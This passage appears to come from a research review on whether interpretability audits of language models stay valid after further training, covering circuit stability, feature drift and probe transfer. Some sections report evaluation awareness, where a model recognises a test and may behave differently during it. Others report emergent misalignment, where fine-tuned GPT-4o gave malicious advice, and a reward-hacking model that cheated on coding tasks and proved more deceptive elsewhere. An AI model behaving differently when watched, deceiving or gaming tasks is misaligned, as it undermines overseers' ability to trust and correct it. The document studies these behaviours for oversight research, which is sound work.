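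If auditors train a new dictionary after the coding update and cannot find the old harmfulness feature, the model may still have it. Comparing several dictionaries from each checkpoint would help distinguish changes in the model from differences caused by the random seed. A crosscoder removes the need to match separate dictionaries, but can introduce its own artefacts.

Seed variation also weakens claims that a feature is absent. If a feature appears in 30 per cent of dictionary training runs, searching one dictionary misses it 70 per cent of the time, and searching five independent dictionaries misses it about 17 per cent of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active less often than stable ones, which is a concern if the model rarely uses the dangerous mechanism.

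### Testing whether two networks share an interpretation

One model can have many valid circuits, so it may be better to ask whether two models work in the same way without first choosing a description of either. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test called *congruity* in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

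To compare models A and B, researchers create variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. In each round, they check whether two variants of A have internal representations at least as similar to each other as to those of a variant of B. They then do the same with A and B swapped. If s is the number of times the answer is yes over n rounds, then

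congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If the models share an interpretation, a variant should be closer to its sibling than to the other model only about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both close to 1. If variants are always closer to their siblings, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

For example, some networks decide whether a list contains each of 1, 2 and 3 exactly once, so they should accept [2, 3, 1] and reject [1, 2, 2]. One kind sorts the list and checks whether the result is [1, 2, 3], while another looks for duplicates by counting, and both give identical answers. Ten rounds give 20 comparisons. For two sorting networks, siblings might be closer in 11 of them, so congruity is 1 − |1.1 − 1| = 0.9. For a sorting and a counting network, siblings might be closer in 19, so congruity is 1 − |1.9 − 1| = 0.1.

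Sun and Toneva tested a version of this task with ten numbers. They wrote four sorting procedures and two counting procedures, and built 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks that used the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 within the sorting procedures and was 0.01 between sorting and counting procedures. On the IOI task, congruity averaged 0.73 within the Pythia model family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

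The comparisons were between separate models, not successive checkpoints of one model, but auditors could run the same test before and after an update. They would still need to know which components lie outside the circuit, so errors in circuit discovery would affect the test's results. The test might also miss a small update that changed the representations less than the deliberate alterations did.

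### Repeating the audit before comparing checkpoints

Before comparing checkpoints from before and after further training, auditors should repeat the audit on the old checkpoint to measure how much the results vary when the model has not changed. The repeats should vary whatever was arbitrary in the original audit, such as the sample of prompts, the random seed and the way the software breaks ties, because running the same code on the same prompts may return an identical circuit every time. The method, its settings, the size of the circuit's parts and the measure of overlap between circuits should stay the same. Repeating the audit on the new checkpoint as well would show whether training had made the results noisier.

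In their work on statistical estimation, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. The average circuit in their bootstrap experiments would not meet that standard.

The auditors should treat a difference as evidence of change only if it is larger than the differences between repeated audits of the same model. If audits of the old assistant overlap with one another by 0.45 to 0.70, the overlap of 0.56 after the coding update is not evidence of change, but an overlap of 0.20 would be. A result within the normal range does not show that the circuit survived, because audits that vary this much would detect only large changes.

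## Following mechanisms through a training run

Auditing a model before and after an update can show that a mechanism changed, but not when or how quickly. To find that out, researchers repeat the same measurement on many checkpoints from a single run. This also helps them distinguish real changes from noise in the audit results, because a chance difference, unlike a real change, tends to disappear at the next checkpoint. Most of these studies use open model families such as Pythia and OLMo, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training.

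### Two abrupt changes

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studied how language models learn to continue patterns from earlier in a text. If a document has mentioned "Zarnik Lowe" once, a model can predict "Lowe" when "Zarnik" appears again, even if the name was never in its training data. Two attention heads, the units that move information between token positions, do this together. A previous-token head in a lower layer marks each position with the token just before it. An induction head in a higher layer then finds a position marked with the current token and raises the probability of the token there.

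They scored how strongly each head attended in this way to repeated random sequences, and measured how much better the model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appeared between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the advantage at the 500th token jumped from under 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) to about 0.4, and the training loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models, which cannot normally form induction heads, showed no jump until the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer was enough. For the largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, the evidence linking induction heads to the jump was mainly that the two appeared at the same time.

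An auditor at 2 billion tokens could have correctly reported that such a model had no induction heads, but the report would have been out of date by 5 billion tokens. The timing seems repeatable. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, found that induction heads emerged soon after 2 billion tokens in most Pythia models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every random seed of Pythia-14M.

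The other classic case is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to get unseen examples right. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) taught a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of all possible pairs and worked out how the finished network computed the answer.

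The network represents a and b as sines and cosines at a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. It combines them using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over the frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. For wrong answers, the cosines at different frequencies partly cancel.

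The researchers used this explanation to define two measures of progress that they could compute at every checkpoint. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when they keep only the key frequencies in its output, so it falls as the trigonometric method improves. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training examples when they remove those frequencies, so it rises as the network relies more on the method. In their main run, the network memorised the training set in about 1,400 steps. Over the next 8,000 steps, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed almost flat. Test loss fell sharply only after about step 9,400, when weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed the memorised solution.

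The internal measures therefore changed thousands of training steps before the network's performance on unseen examples did. But the researchers identified the key frequencies from the finished network, so nobody could have computed these measures during the original run.

### Components that change roles

Mechanisms can also change after a model has learned a task. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues found that head 6 of layer 4 started copying names at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head was the main successor head, which raises the probability of "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost that function towards the end of the 300-billion-token run, just as a head in the top layer took it up. Despite these changes, performance on the tasks that depend on these heads stayed broadly steady.

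The researchers examined the IOI task to see whether the models' method had changed as well. In this task, the right answer is the name that is not repeated. In the finished model, some heads detect the repeated name and others pass this information on. Name-mover heads then copy the remaining name, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated one. At each checkpoint, the researchers found the heads that had each role and disrupted them. They divided the resulting damage by the damage from disrupting everything that could affect the same step. These ratios were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the final step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. None shifted dramatically when individual heads changed roles.

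The method stayed the same only in terms of roles, because the researchers searched for the heads that filled them again each time. An audit that described the sequence of roles would still have been right at 300 billion tokens, but one that named head 6 of layer 4 as the head that copies the name would have been wrong after 30 billion. For the chat assistant, the auditors should therefore record what each refusal component does and the test that identifies it, so that later auditors can find whichever component then does the job. A safeguard that monitors or edits particular heads by number would still need updating whenever the roles move to other heads.

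The evidence for a stable method comes from one simple task and one model family, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of methods. Refusal could well be one of those harder tasks. They also compared which components made up each circuit across checkpoints for four tasks. The components changed less in larger models, but the circuit for choosing "he" or "she" changed considerably even late in training. Some of that change may be noise, since they extracted circuits from as few as 70 prompts. Noise is less likely to explain the changes of role, because the researchers scored each head's behaviour directly.

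*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in how OLMo-7B recalls facts such as the capital of Canada. The study analysed 40 snapshots up to 838 billion tokens, plus the final model at about 2.7 trillion. The set of heads that contributed to predictions of all kinds stayed fairly consistent with the final set throughout. But the set that contributed only to answers about particular facts had an overlap of only 0.2 with the final set, even at the last snapshot before the final model.

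Almost 2 trillion tokens separate those two checkpoints, so the low overlap does not show that the heads changed quickly. The fixed threshold for each category can also make small changes look like turnover. Still, the model first reached 80 per cent accuracy on questions about places by step 25,000 and on questions about people by step 70,000. Both came well before the 838-billion-token snapshot at step 200,000, so much of the reorganisation happened after the model could usually give the right answer. The MLP blocks changed less than the attention heads, so findings about the MLP blocks may stay valid longer.

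Resuming pretraining on new text may change a model's mechanisms again. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) tracked the circuits that models such as GPT-2 small form for new facts. The share of mover heads rose from almost zero and the share of relation heads fell, mostly in the middle and deeper layers. Both shares settled after a turning point. An audit of such a circuit is likely to stay valid longer if auditors wait until the circuit has settled.

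### Features over pretraining

Components can change roles while the model keeps the same features. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) followed features across 32 snapshots of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using crosscoders trained on all of each model's snapshots. Some features existed at random initialisation and gradually decayed. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens.

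Feature directions also turned sharply around that step, ending up almost at right angles to their earlier positions. A frozen probe from before the turn would probably have failed after it. The directions then rotated slowly, and at the end of training they still clearly resembled those just after the turn.

Ge and colleagues found that most features that emerged during training were present in more than 60 per cent of their 32 snapshots. This percentage understates how persistent the features were, because 20 of the snapshots came from before step 10,000. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 could be present in at most 21 snapshots, or 66 per cent, so if it was present in more than 60 per cent, it lasted for almost all the remaining snapshots. They judged presence by the length of a feature's vector in the dictionary. As a check, they trained separate probes at each snapshot and found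 that longer vectors generally went with lower probe error.

The model's use of its features was less stable. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", the model has to ignore "desk" and match the verb to "teachers". Three features that respond to phrases like "near the desk" each contributed most to the right answer at different points in training. A representation claim about any of the three could have held throughout, but a causal claim that one of them was the most important would have stopped being true.

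Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured such changes for the same kind of grammar task. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would hurt the model's choice of verb at each of three checkpoints. They then divided each effect by the total, ignoring signs:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / (sum of |effect| over the three checkpoints).

In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from near chance at 128 million tokens to above 90 per cent by 4 billion, then stayed level until 286 billion. But the model relied on partly different features at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Many of the most important features mattered at both checkpoints, while many others mattered almost entirely at one. For example, a feature that detects prepositions had 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99 shares of its importance at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

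Bayazit and colleagues estimated each feature's effect with a gradient approximation instead of removing the feature, and they interpreted the features by hand. They checked that their crosscoders reconstructed activations well under three random seeds, but this does not show that the same features would reappear. The general result is better supported than the history of any one feature, especially because activations in OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B continued to change after accuracy levelled off.

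### Supervised fine-tuning in Olmo 3

An audit of a chat assistant usually has to stay valid through post-training, which the Pythia studies do not cover. Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, has public checkpoints from both pretraining and the later stages.

In an exploratory study, Maruyama and Pace tracked the harmfulness direction in the 7-billion-parameter model over 39 checkpoints, from initialisation to the finished Instruct model. At each checkpoint, they calculated the direction as the difference between the average layer-15 activations for harmful and harmless prompts. The directions fell into three groups by similarity, from early and middle pretraining, late pretraining, and post-training. Uneven gaps between checkpoints may exaggerate some of the boundaries, but the researchers think the shift from the base model to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is real.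 The average for harmless prompts moved at the same times as the average for harmful ones, which suggests that training was reorganising the activations generally.

They also tested directions from one checkpoint on the others. Directions from steps 1,000 and 10,000 separated harmful from harmless prompts throughout pretraining but did much worse after post-training. Directions from about step 80,000 onwards worked well on both late pretraining and post-training checkpoints, an encouraging sign that old probes can stay useful.

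However, the test was too easy, since even a direction from an almost untrained network had an AUROC of about 0.9 on ordinary test prompts. This is presumably because harmful prompts contain distinctive words. When the researchers had the prompts rewritten in different vocabulary, the scores of early directions fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, so the transfer between checkpoints may partly reflect words that the prompts share. In steering, which is a stricter test, directions from post-training changed the Instruct model's refusal rate much more than those from late pretraining, which changed it only modestly.

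*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied whether models represent being tested. This matters to auditors because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. The researchers took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they suggested a real user or an evaluation, and used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a direction. They did this for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models at four stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model after preference training with DPO, and the finished reasoning model, Think.

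The direction already separated test prompts from real conversations in the base models, and SFT made the separation clearer. The cosine similarity between the base model's direction and those of the later stages was 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger, or angles of about 44 and 34 degrees. Between any two of the three later stages, it was at least 0.998, an angle of less than 4 degrees. An auditor who took the direction from the SFT checkpoint could have expected it to change little during the rest of post-training.

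The behaviour linked to it changed more. Heidari and colleagues used another model to judge whether each of 3,000 responses per checkpoint showed any sign of awareness of being tested.

| Stage | Responses showing awareness, 7B | Responses showing awareness, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| SFT | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Think | 3.2% | 6.1% |

In the 32-billion-parameter model, the rate rose by more than half between DPO and Think while the direction stayed almost the same. The effect of steering along the direction grew at each stage in the 7-billion-parameter model, but in the larger one it was strongest in the base model, weaker after SFT and DPO, and stronger again in Think. An old probe could therefore stay aligned with the model's representation even after the auditors' conclusions about behaviour were out of date.

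In *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) measured the behaviour more often within each stage. They ran 444 harmful or adversarial prompts eight times each on 32-billion-parameter checkpoints and counted how often the model mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in a test. The rate was about 1.2 per cent at the end of pretraining. It was much higher during SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and then rose by about half on average over ten checkpoints of reinforcement learning. Heidari and colleagues did not see the fall at DPO in their model of the same size, perhaps because the two studies used different prompts and judges. Both studies found large increases with SFT and again by the end of post-training.

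The SFT data may explain the first increase. For 6,735 safety prompts that appeared in both the SFT and DPO datasets, 21 per cent of the SFT responses mentioned a possible evaluation, compared with 8 per cent of the responses that DPO trained the model to prefer. The lower rate in the DPO data may also explain the fall during DPO, although the rejected responses mentioned evaluations even less often.

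### A narrow fine-tune with broad effects

Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on thousands of coding answers with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by fine-tuning models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on correct advice had no such effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made a reasoning model increasingly misaligned. In their written reasoning, some of the resulting models referred to playing a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

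To find the internal cause, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations over pretraining text. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same 44 test questions and ranked the features by how much their average activation increased after fine-tuning. They then steered the models with the top 1,000 features to see which could cause misalignment in the original model and suppress it in the fine-tuned ones. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Among the models they examined, the change in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

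The original model could already represent this persona, and fine-tuning made it more active. An auditor who examined GPT-4o before fine-tuning might have found the feature and still correctly reported that the model had no tendency to give malicious answers. That report would no longer have been true after fine-tuning.

Features that become more active are only part of the explanation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that became less active. Adding many of these back made misaligned models behave better, but manipulating them had only limited success in making a model misaligned. OpenAI interprets them as protective features, several of which relate to answering questions or giving advice. A monitor that tracks only increases in dangerous features would miss the loss of protective ones.

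The change was also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took a model misaligned by training on insecure code and reduced its misalignment score to 0.1 per cent with 35 steps of training on secure code, or to 0.5 per cent with 35 steps on correct health advice. A very short update can therefore change broad behaviour in either direction.

### Using transitions to trigger a re-audit

A developer who cannot audit every checkpoint might re-audit only when there is a sign of an important change. Task accuracy is a poor signal, since it stayed level while Pythia's heads changed roles and its grammar features were replaced. A probe's direction is a better signal for some changes. In Olmo 3, tracking the direction of a probe for evaluation awareness would have prompted a re-audit after SFT, but not after the later training that made the 32-billion-parameter model mention evaluations more often.

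The toxic persona feature looks more promising. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000-example datasets with different proportions of bad answers. Misalignment became measurable when 25 per cent of the answers were bad for subtly wrong health advice, and 75 per cent for insecure code. The feature's activation had already increased substantially at 5 per cent, where the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the main misalignment test but was more deceptive on others.

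These results do not show how much warning the feature would give during a run. The researchers ran a separate fine-tune for each proportion of bad data, so the comparison shows that the feature responds to smaller proportions, not that it responds at an earlier step. They had also chosen the feature by studying models they already knew were misaligned. The measures for grokking similarly depended on knowing the finished mechanism.

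Wang and colleagues tested part of the method without that knowledge. They ranked features by how much each changed on the fine-tuning data alone, and the toxic persona feature and three related sarcasm features were still in the top 100. Someone reading through those 100 might have noticed the problem, but the researchers did not test whether they could tell which features mattered without the misalignment questions. They also point out that their fine-tunes were short and narrow, so the relevant features stood out. Ordinary post-training changes much more at once, and a developer would need to know how often the same features rise when nothing is wrong.

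A control model can remove some of these irrelevant changes. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) compares changes from misaligned training with those from control fine-tuning in the same domain, which cancels out features that change only because of the subject matter. It then takes the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each domain. The final selection is manual and favours the kinds of feature that earlier work had linked to misalignment, such as jailbreak instructions and toxic content, so it could miss a new kind of problem even if that problem is on the list.

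Checkpoints can also be too far apart to catch a change. Pythia's developers saved one every 1,000 steps for most of the run, so only one or two fall within the roughly 2.5 billion tokens over which induction heads formed. The 35-step reversal in GPT-4o would fit between two such checkpoints. To catch changes from short fine-tunes, a check that triggers a new audit would have to run during training, or at least at the end of every fine-tune, however small.

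Developers can sometimes get an earlier warning from the training data. Anyone who searched Olmo 3's SFT responses for mentions of evaluations before training began could have predicted that the model would learn to mention them. Developers cannot run this check in advance for reinforcement learning, because the model writes its own responses during training. Bharadwaj and Kirk could not examine those responses for Olmo 3 afterward, because the developer had not released them.

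## Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning

A developer who relies on an old audit often has only two checkpoints to compare, the one the auditors examined and the one now ready for release. The first researchers to compare mechanisms in such pairs concluded that fine-tuning leaves most of the mechanisms in place, in which case many audit findings would still hold. Later researchers used tasks that the models had to learn during fine-tuning, and found much more change.

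### The early case for persistence

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers whose abilities they could control. They compiled some from a program, so they knew the mechanism in advance, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In one experiment, they took a model that counted one letter in a string and fine-tuned it to count a different letter. The model seemed to lose its original ability, but probes could still read the old count from its activations, and removing a small number of neurons restored the old behaviour.

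"Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks" concluded that fine-tuning had usually added a thin "wrapper" over an ability that was still there. A few steps of training on a related task were enough to revive the ability. Language models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, gave similar results.

This result supports assuming that a capability found in an audit remains after fine-tuning, even if the model no longer shows it in tests. But if safety training only adds a wrapper, a developer can remove it by accident while fine-tuning for something else, as Jain and colleagues warned. After the coding update, the chat assistant could still know how to make a weapon but have lost the mechanism for refusing to share that knowledge.

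In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied entity tracking in Llama-7B. The model reads a text such as "The apple is in Box F, the key is in Box Q" and has to complete "Box F contains the". They used path patching, which tests particular routes through the network, to find a circuit of attention heads that tracks the position of the right object and then retrieves its name. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, one trained for chat and two for arithmetic, and found that largely the same circuit performed the task in all three. In the arithmetic models, the circuit alone was more accurate than the whole original model.

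The researchers also copied activations from the fine-tuned models into the original one and traced most of the improvement to better handling of positional information. An audit that described how this circuit works would therefore have stayed correct, but its accuracy figures would have been outdated.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. They trained a probe to recognise toxic text and used its direction to find MLP neurons that push the model towards toxic words. After DPO, the model wrote much less toxic text, but these neurons had hardly changed. Small changes across the network had shifted the residual stream so that it activated the neurons less. Strengthening the input weights of a few of them brought the toxicity back.

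If an auditor had listed the toxic neurons before DPO, the list would still be right afterward about where they are and what they do when active. But the claim that they drive the model's output would mostly be false, because training bypassed them.

All three studies started with something the model could already do and examined what fine-tuning did to it. This is a good way to find mechanisms that survive, but it may overstate how often they survive when a model learns something new.

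### Fine-tuning on tasks the model cannot yet do

In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) object to the earlier work because GPT-2 already gets about 98 per cent of IOI prompts right, so fine-tuning on that task can do little except strengthen what is there. So they chose five kinds of maths problem on which their models did badly at first. Pythia-1.4B, for example, correctly continued 15.7 per cent of number sequences before fine-tuning and 92.7 per cent after one of the LoRA runs.

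They extracted a circuit from the original model and from each of ten checkpoints during fine-tuning, using EAP-IG and keeping the top 5 per cent of connections. They then calculated a change rate for the circuit's components (nodes) and another for its connections (edges):

change rate = average over successive checkpoints of (number that changed ÷ number in the initial circuit).

Connections changed at two to three times the rate of components. They also changed more than components under full fine-tuning and in two larger models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. The early layers hardly changed, while most of the added and deleted connections were in the middle layers. Changes became less frequent as fine-tuning went on.

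For the chat assistant, this would mean that a list of refusal components stays accurate for longer than a description of the connections between them. Re-auditors who compared only the lists could conclude that the circuit was intact when many of its connections were new.

Part of the gap comes from how the study counts changes. A component stays in the circuit as long as one of its connections does, so an attention head that swaps nine of its ten connections counts as unchanged. A connection that drops below the cut-off and later returns counts as two changes. The change rate also includes variation between repeated searches of the same checkpoint, which can be large.

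A further experiment suggests that the changes are more than noise. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original model again, giving a higher LoRA rank to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on number sequences reached 92.2 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent when five random layers got the higher rank. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, the figures were 82.7 and 77.5 per cent. The circuit comparison had therefore found layers that mattered for learning the task, but it could be made only after the model had already been fine-tuned once.

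Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked circuits through supervised fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Instead of counting which connections passed a cut-off, they measured how much each connection's causal effect I(e) had changed since the start and added up the changes:

circuit distance = Σ |I(e) before − I(e) after|.

This avoids treating a tiny change near the cut-off as the loss of a connection. In both models, circuits changed much more in the attention heads than in the MLP blocks. On induction, the task of continuing a repeated pattern, Mistral's attention distance was about twice its MLP distance (1.65 against 0.84 in the study's scaled units). On FEVER, a set of factual statements, both distances were smaller, at 1.15 and 0.46. Circuits changed less on tasks the model had already mastered, but fine-tuning still replaced many of the important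 components on a pronoun task where the model started above 85 per cent accuracy.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine-tuning only strengthens existing circuits. But some of the difference between attention and MLP blocks may be measurement error, since noisier estimates produce larger distances even when nothing has changed. When the researchers extracted circuits from two random fifths of the induction data at the same checkpoint, the rankings of attention connections had a correlation of only 0.66, compared with 0.85 for MLP connections.

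*Navigating by Old Maps* also tested whether the old circuit shows where new learning will happen. The researchers found the 800 most important components in the original Mistral model, froze the rest and fine-tuned on arithmetic. This worked no better than training 800 components chosen at random, whereas choosing them from the circuit of an already fine-tuned model gave a clear advantage. An old circuit is therefore a poor guide to which parts of a model an update will use, and re-auditors who examine only the old refusal components may be examining the wrong ones.

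### Predicting the circuit before training

If a developer could predict the circuit that fine-tuning will produce, auditors would know where to look before the full training run had finished. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to predict it from the original weights and a very small trial fine-tune, which uses 1 per cent of the training data for one epoch at 1 per cent of the normal learning rate. The trial gives a direction Δ in which the weights begin to move, and the method extends that direction by a factor K to approximate the full run.

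Every component has a score s(θ), an estimate of its causal effect on the task when the weights are θ. Let g(θ) be the gradient of that score, which shows how it responds to changes in the weights. The predicted score is then

s(later) ≈ s(θ) + ½[g(θ) + g(θ + KΔ)]·KΔ.

The second term is the average of the slopes at the start and end of the predicted path, multiplied by the distance K. Suppose a component's score is now 0.1 and rises by 0.02 per trial-sized step at the start of the path and by 0.04 per step at the end. If K is 10, the predicted score is 0.1 + ½(0.02 + 0.04) × 10 = 0.4. A component that does little in the original model can therefore rank near the top of the predicted circuit.

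The researchers compared the predictions with circuits from a fully fine-tuned Mistral-7B. The table gives the percentage of each circuit's top 50 components that were also in the fine-tuned model's top 50. In the docstring task, the model must name the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

| Task | Original model | Model after the trial fine-tune | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 22% | 18% | 28% |
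| Pronoun choice | 18% | 22% | 36% |
| IOI | 20% | 22% | 32% |
| Docstring | 24% | 22% | 28% |

The prediction was better than the old circuit on every task, but even at its best it missed 32 of the 50 components. On average, the trial model's circuit was no closer to the final circuit than the original model's was, so auditing a model after a short test run could give false reassurance about the full run.

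In the IOI task, the predicted circuit had more intermediate components than the original model's circuit. *Beyond Static Interpretability* interprets these as mechanisms that the original model lacks. Running the predicted circuit alone also came closer to the output of the fine-tuned model's circuit, with a KL divergence of 0.93 instead of 1.72. This supports the prediction but does not establish that the extra components form a new mechanism. To show that, researchers would have to disable the components and find that they matter in the fine-tuned model but not in the original.

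The prediction also depended partly on the fully fine-tuned model, because the researchers chose the range of K for each task by checking which values best matched that model. They later trained a small network to choose K automatically, but they used the same overlap as its training target. An auditor working before an update would not have the fine-tuned model to compare against. There is also no baseline from repeated searches of the fine-tuned model for judging the low overlap with the original circuits.

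### What a model represents and how it answers

Circuit comparisons mix changes in what a model represents with changes in how it uses that information to answer. Laubrock separated the two kinds of change by comparing probes with the models' own answers in open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters: two sizes of Gemma 3, plus Qwen3, OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus 1.5.

The main task was to judge whether a German text was written by a human or an AI. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each with AI-written counterparts. Each prompt contained the text, followed by a question about who had written it. The score was log P("AI") − log P("human"), which measures how strongly the model leans towards either answer, even if it gives the same one every time.

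Laubrock measured how well the scores separated the two kinds of text with d′, a measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 is guessing, and a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. If d′ is negative, the model leans more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts.

Probes separated the texts well in every model, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper articles and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' answers were often close to chance or worse. Post-training lowered d′ for the answers by 0.34 on average, and lowered it in 14 of 18 comparisons between an original and a final model. In Qwen3, for example, it fell from −0.36 to −1.01 on newspaper articles. Where checkpoints from each stage were available, most of the drop came during supervised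 fine-tuning.

Laubrock then trained probes on one checkpoint and tested them on the other. On activations at the tokens of the text, average d′ fell by no more than 0.15 at any depth. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, it fell by 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. Much of the models' representation of the texts had therefore kept the same form, but the activations behind the answers had changed considerably.

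Most of the probes for newspaper articles and textbook summaries already had the maximum measurable score, so they could not reveal small losses. The chats are a better test, and the largest loss for any model on them was 0.16. Laubrock also standardised each checkpoint's activations separately, so the result supports reusing a probe's direction but does not show that a safety monitor would have the same error rates at its old threshold.

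### Finding where the change took place

To locate the change, Laubrock stitched the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The layers can be joined without conversion because both checkpoints come from the same original weights and still encode information in similar ways. If post-training had changed only the last stage of answering, the source of the upper layers would determine how well the stitched model performed.

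The table shows d′ for Apertus, which has 32 layers, on textbook summaries.

| First 8 layers | Other 24 layers | d′ of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| Original | Fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| Fine-tuned | Original | −0.50 |

The result depended on the first eight layers. The fine-tuned upper layers judged the texts at least as well as the original model when combined with the original early layers, but the original upper layers did badly when combined with the fine-tuned early layers. In OLMo 2, the first 16 original layers were enough to restore the original score, and the first six fine-tuned layers were enough to produce the full drop.

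Two of the stitched Apertus models scored outside the range of the models they came from, so joining mismatched layers has effects of its own. As a control, Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints and tested them on factual questions that post-training had barely affected, and the scores stayed close to the originals. But this doesn't completely rule out that the stitching affected the results on the textbook summaries. The models were far from chance on the factual questions but near chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can more easily reorder the texts.

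Stitching replaces activations at every token, so Laubrock patched the text separately from the question and answer cue to find out which tokens mattered. Patching the original model's activations for the text into the fine-tuned Apertus model at layer 16 left d′ close to chance, at −0.11. Patching in the original activations for the question and answer cue raised d′ to 0.41, close to the original model's 0.43. The reverse exchange, from the fine-tuned model into the original, lowered d′ to −0.42. The pattern was the same in OLMo 2.

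Patching at more layers showed that the text activations below the middle of Apertus carried 22 to 64 per cent of the change, depending on the layer and direction of the exchange. In OLMo 2, they carried none of it at any layer. From layer 14 upwards, the change in both models was in the activations after the text. Even small differences in the lower layers of Apertus affected the answer, although the probes had suggested that post-training left the text representation almost unchanged.

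### When post-training repairs an answer

Laubrock's second task used public data and gave the opposite result. The models had to classify negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", as true or false. Probes decoded the truth of these statements perfectly in all six original models, but some did not use that information in their answers. The original OLMo 2 had a d′ of only 0.80, and the original Apertus had −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 2 scored 3.36 and Apertus scored 4.54, the highest possible score.

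The improvement arose in different places in the two models. When Laubrock copied the fine-tuned OLMo 2's activations for the statement into the original model at layer 12, this reproduced 82 per cent of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how OLMo 2 represented the statement, and the original model's upper layers could already use the improved representation. In Apertus, copying the activations from positions after the statement reproduced 96 per cent of the improvement at layer 10, while copying those for the statement itself reproduced no more than 23 per cent at any layer.

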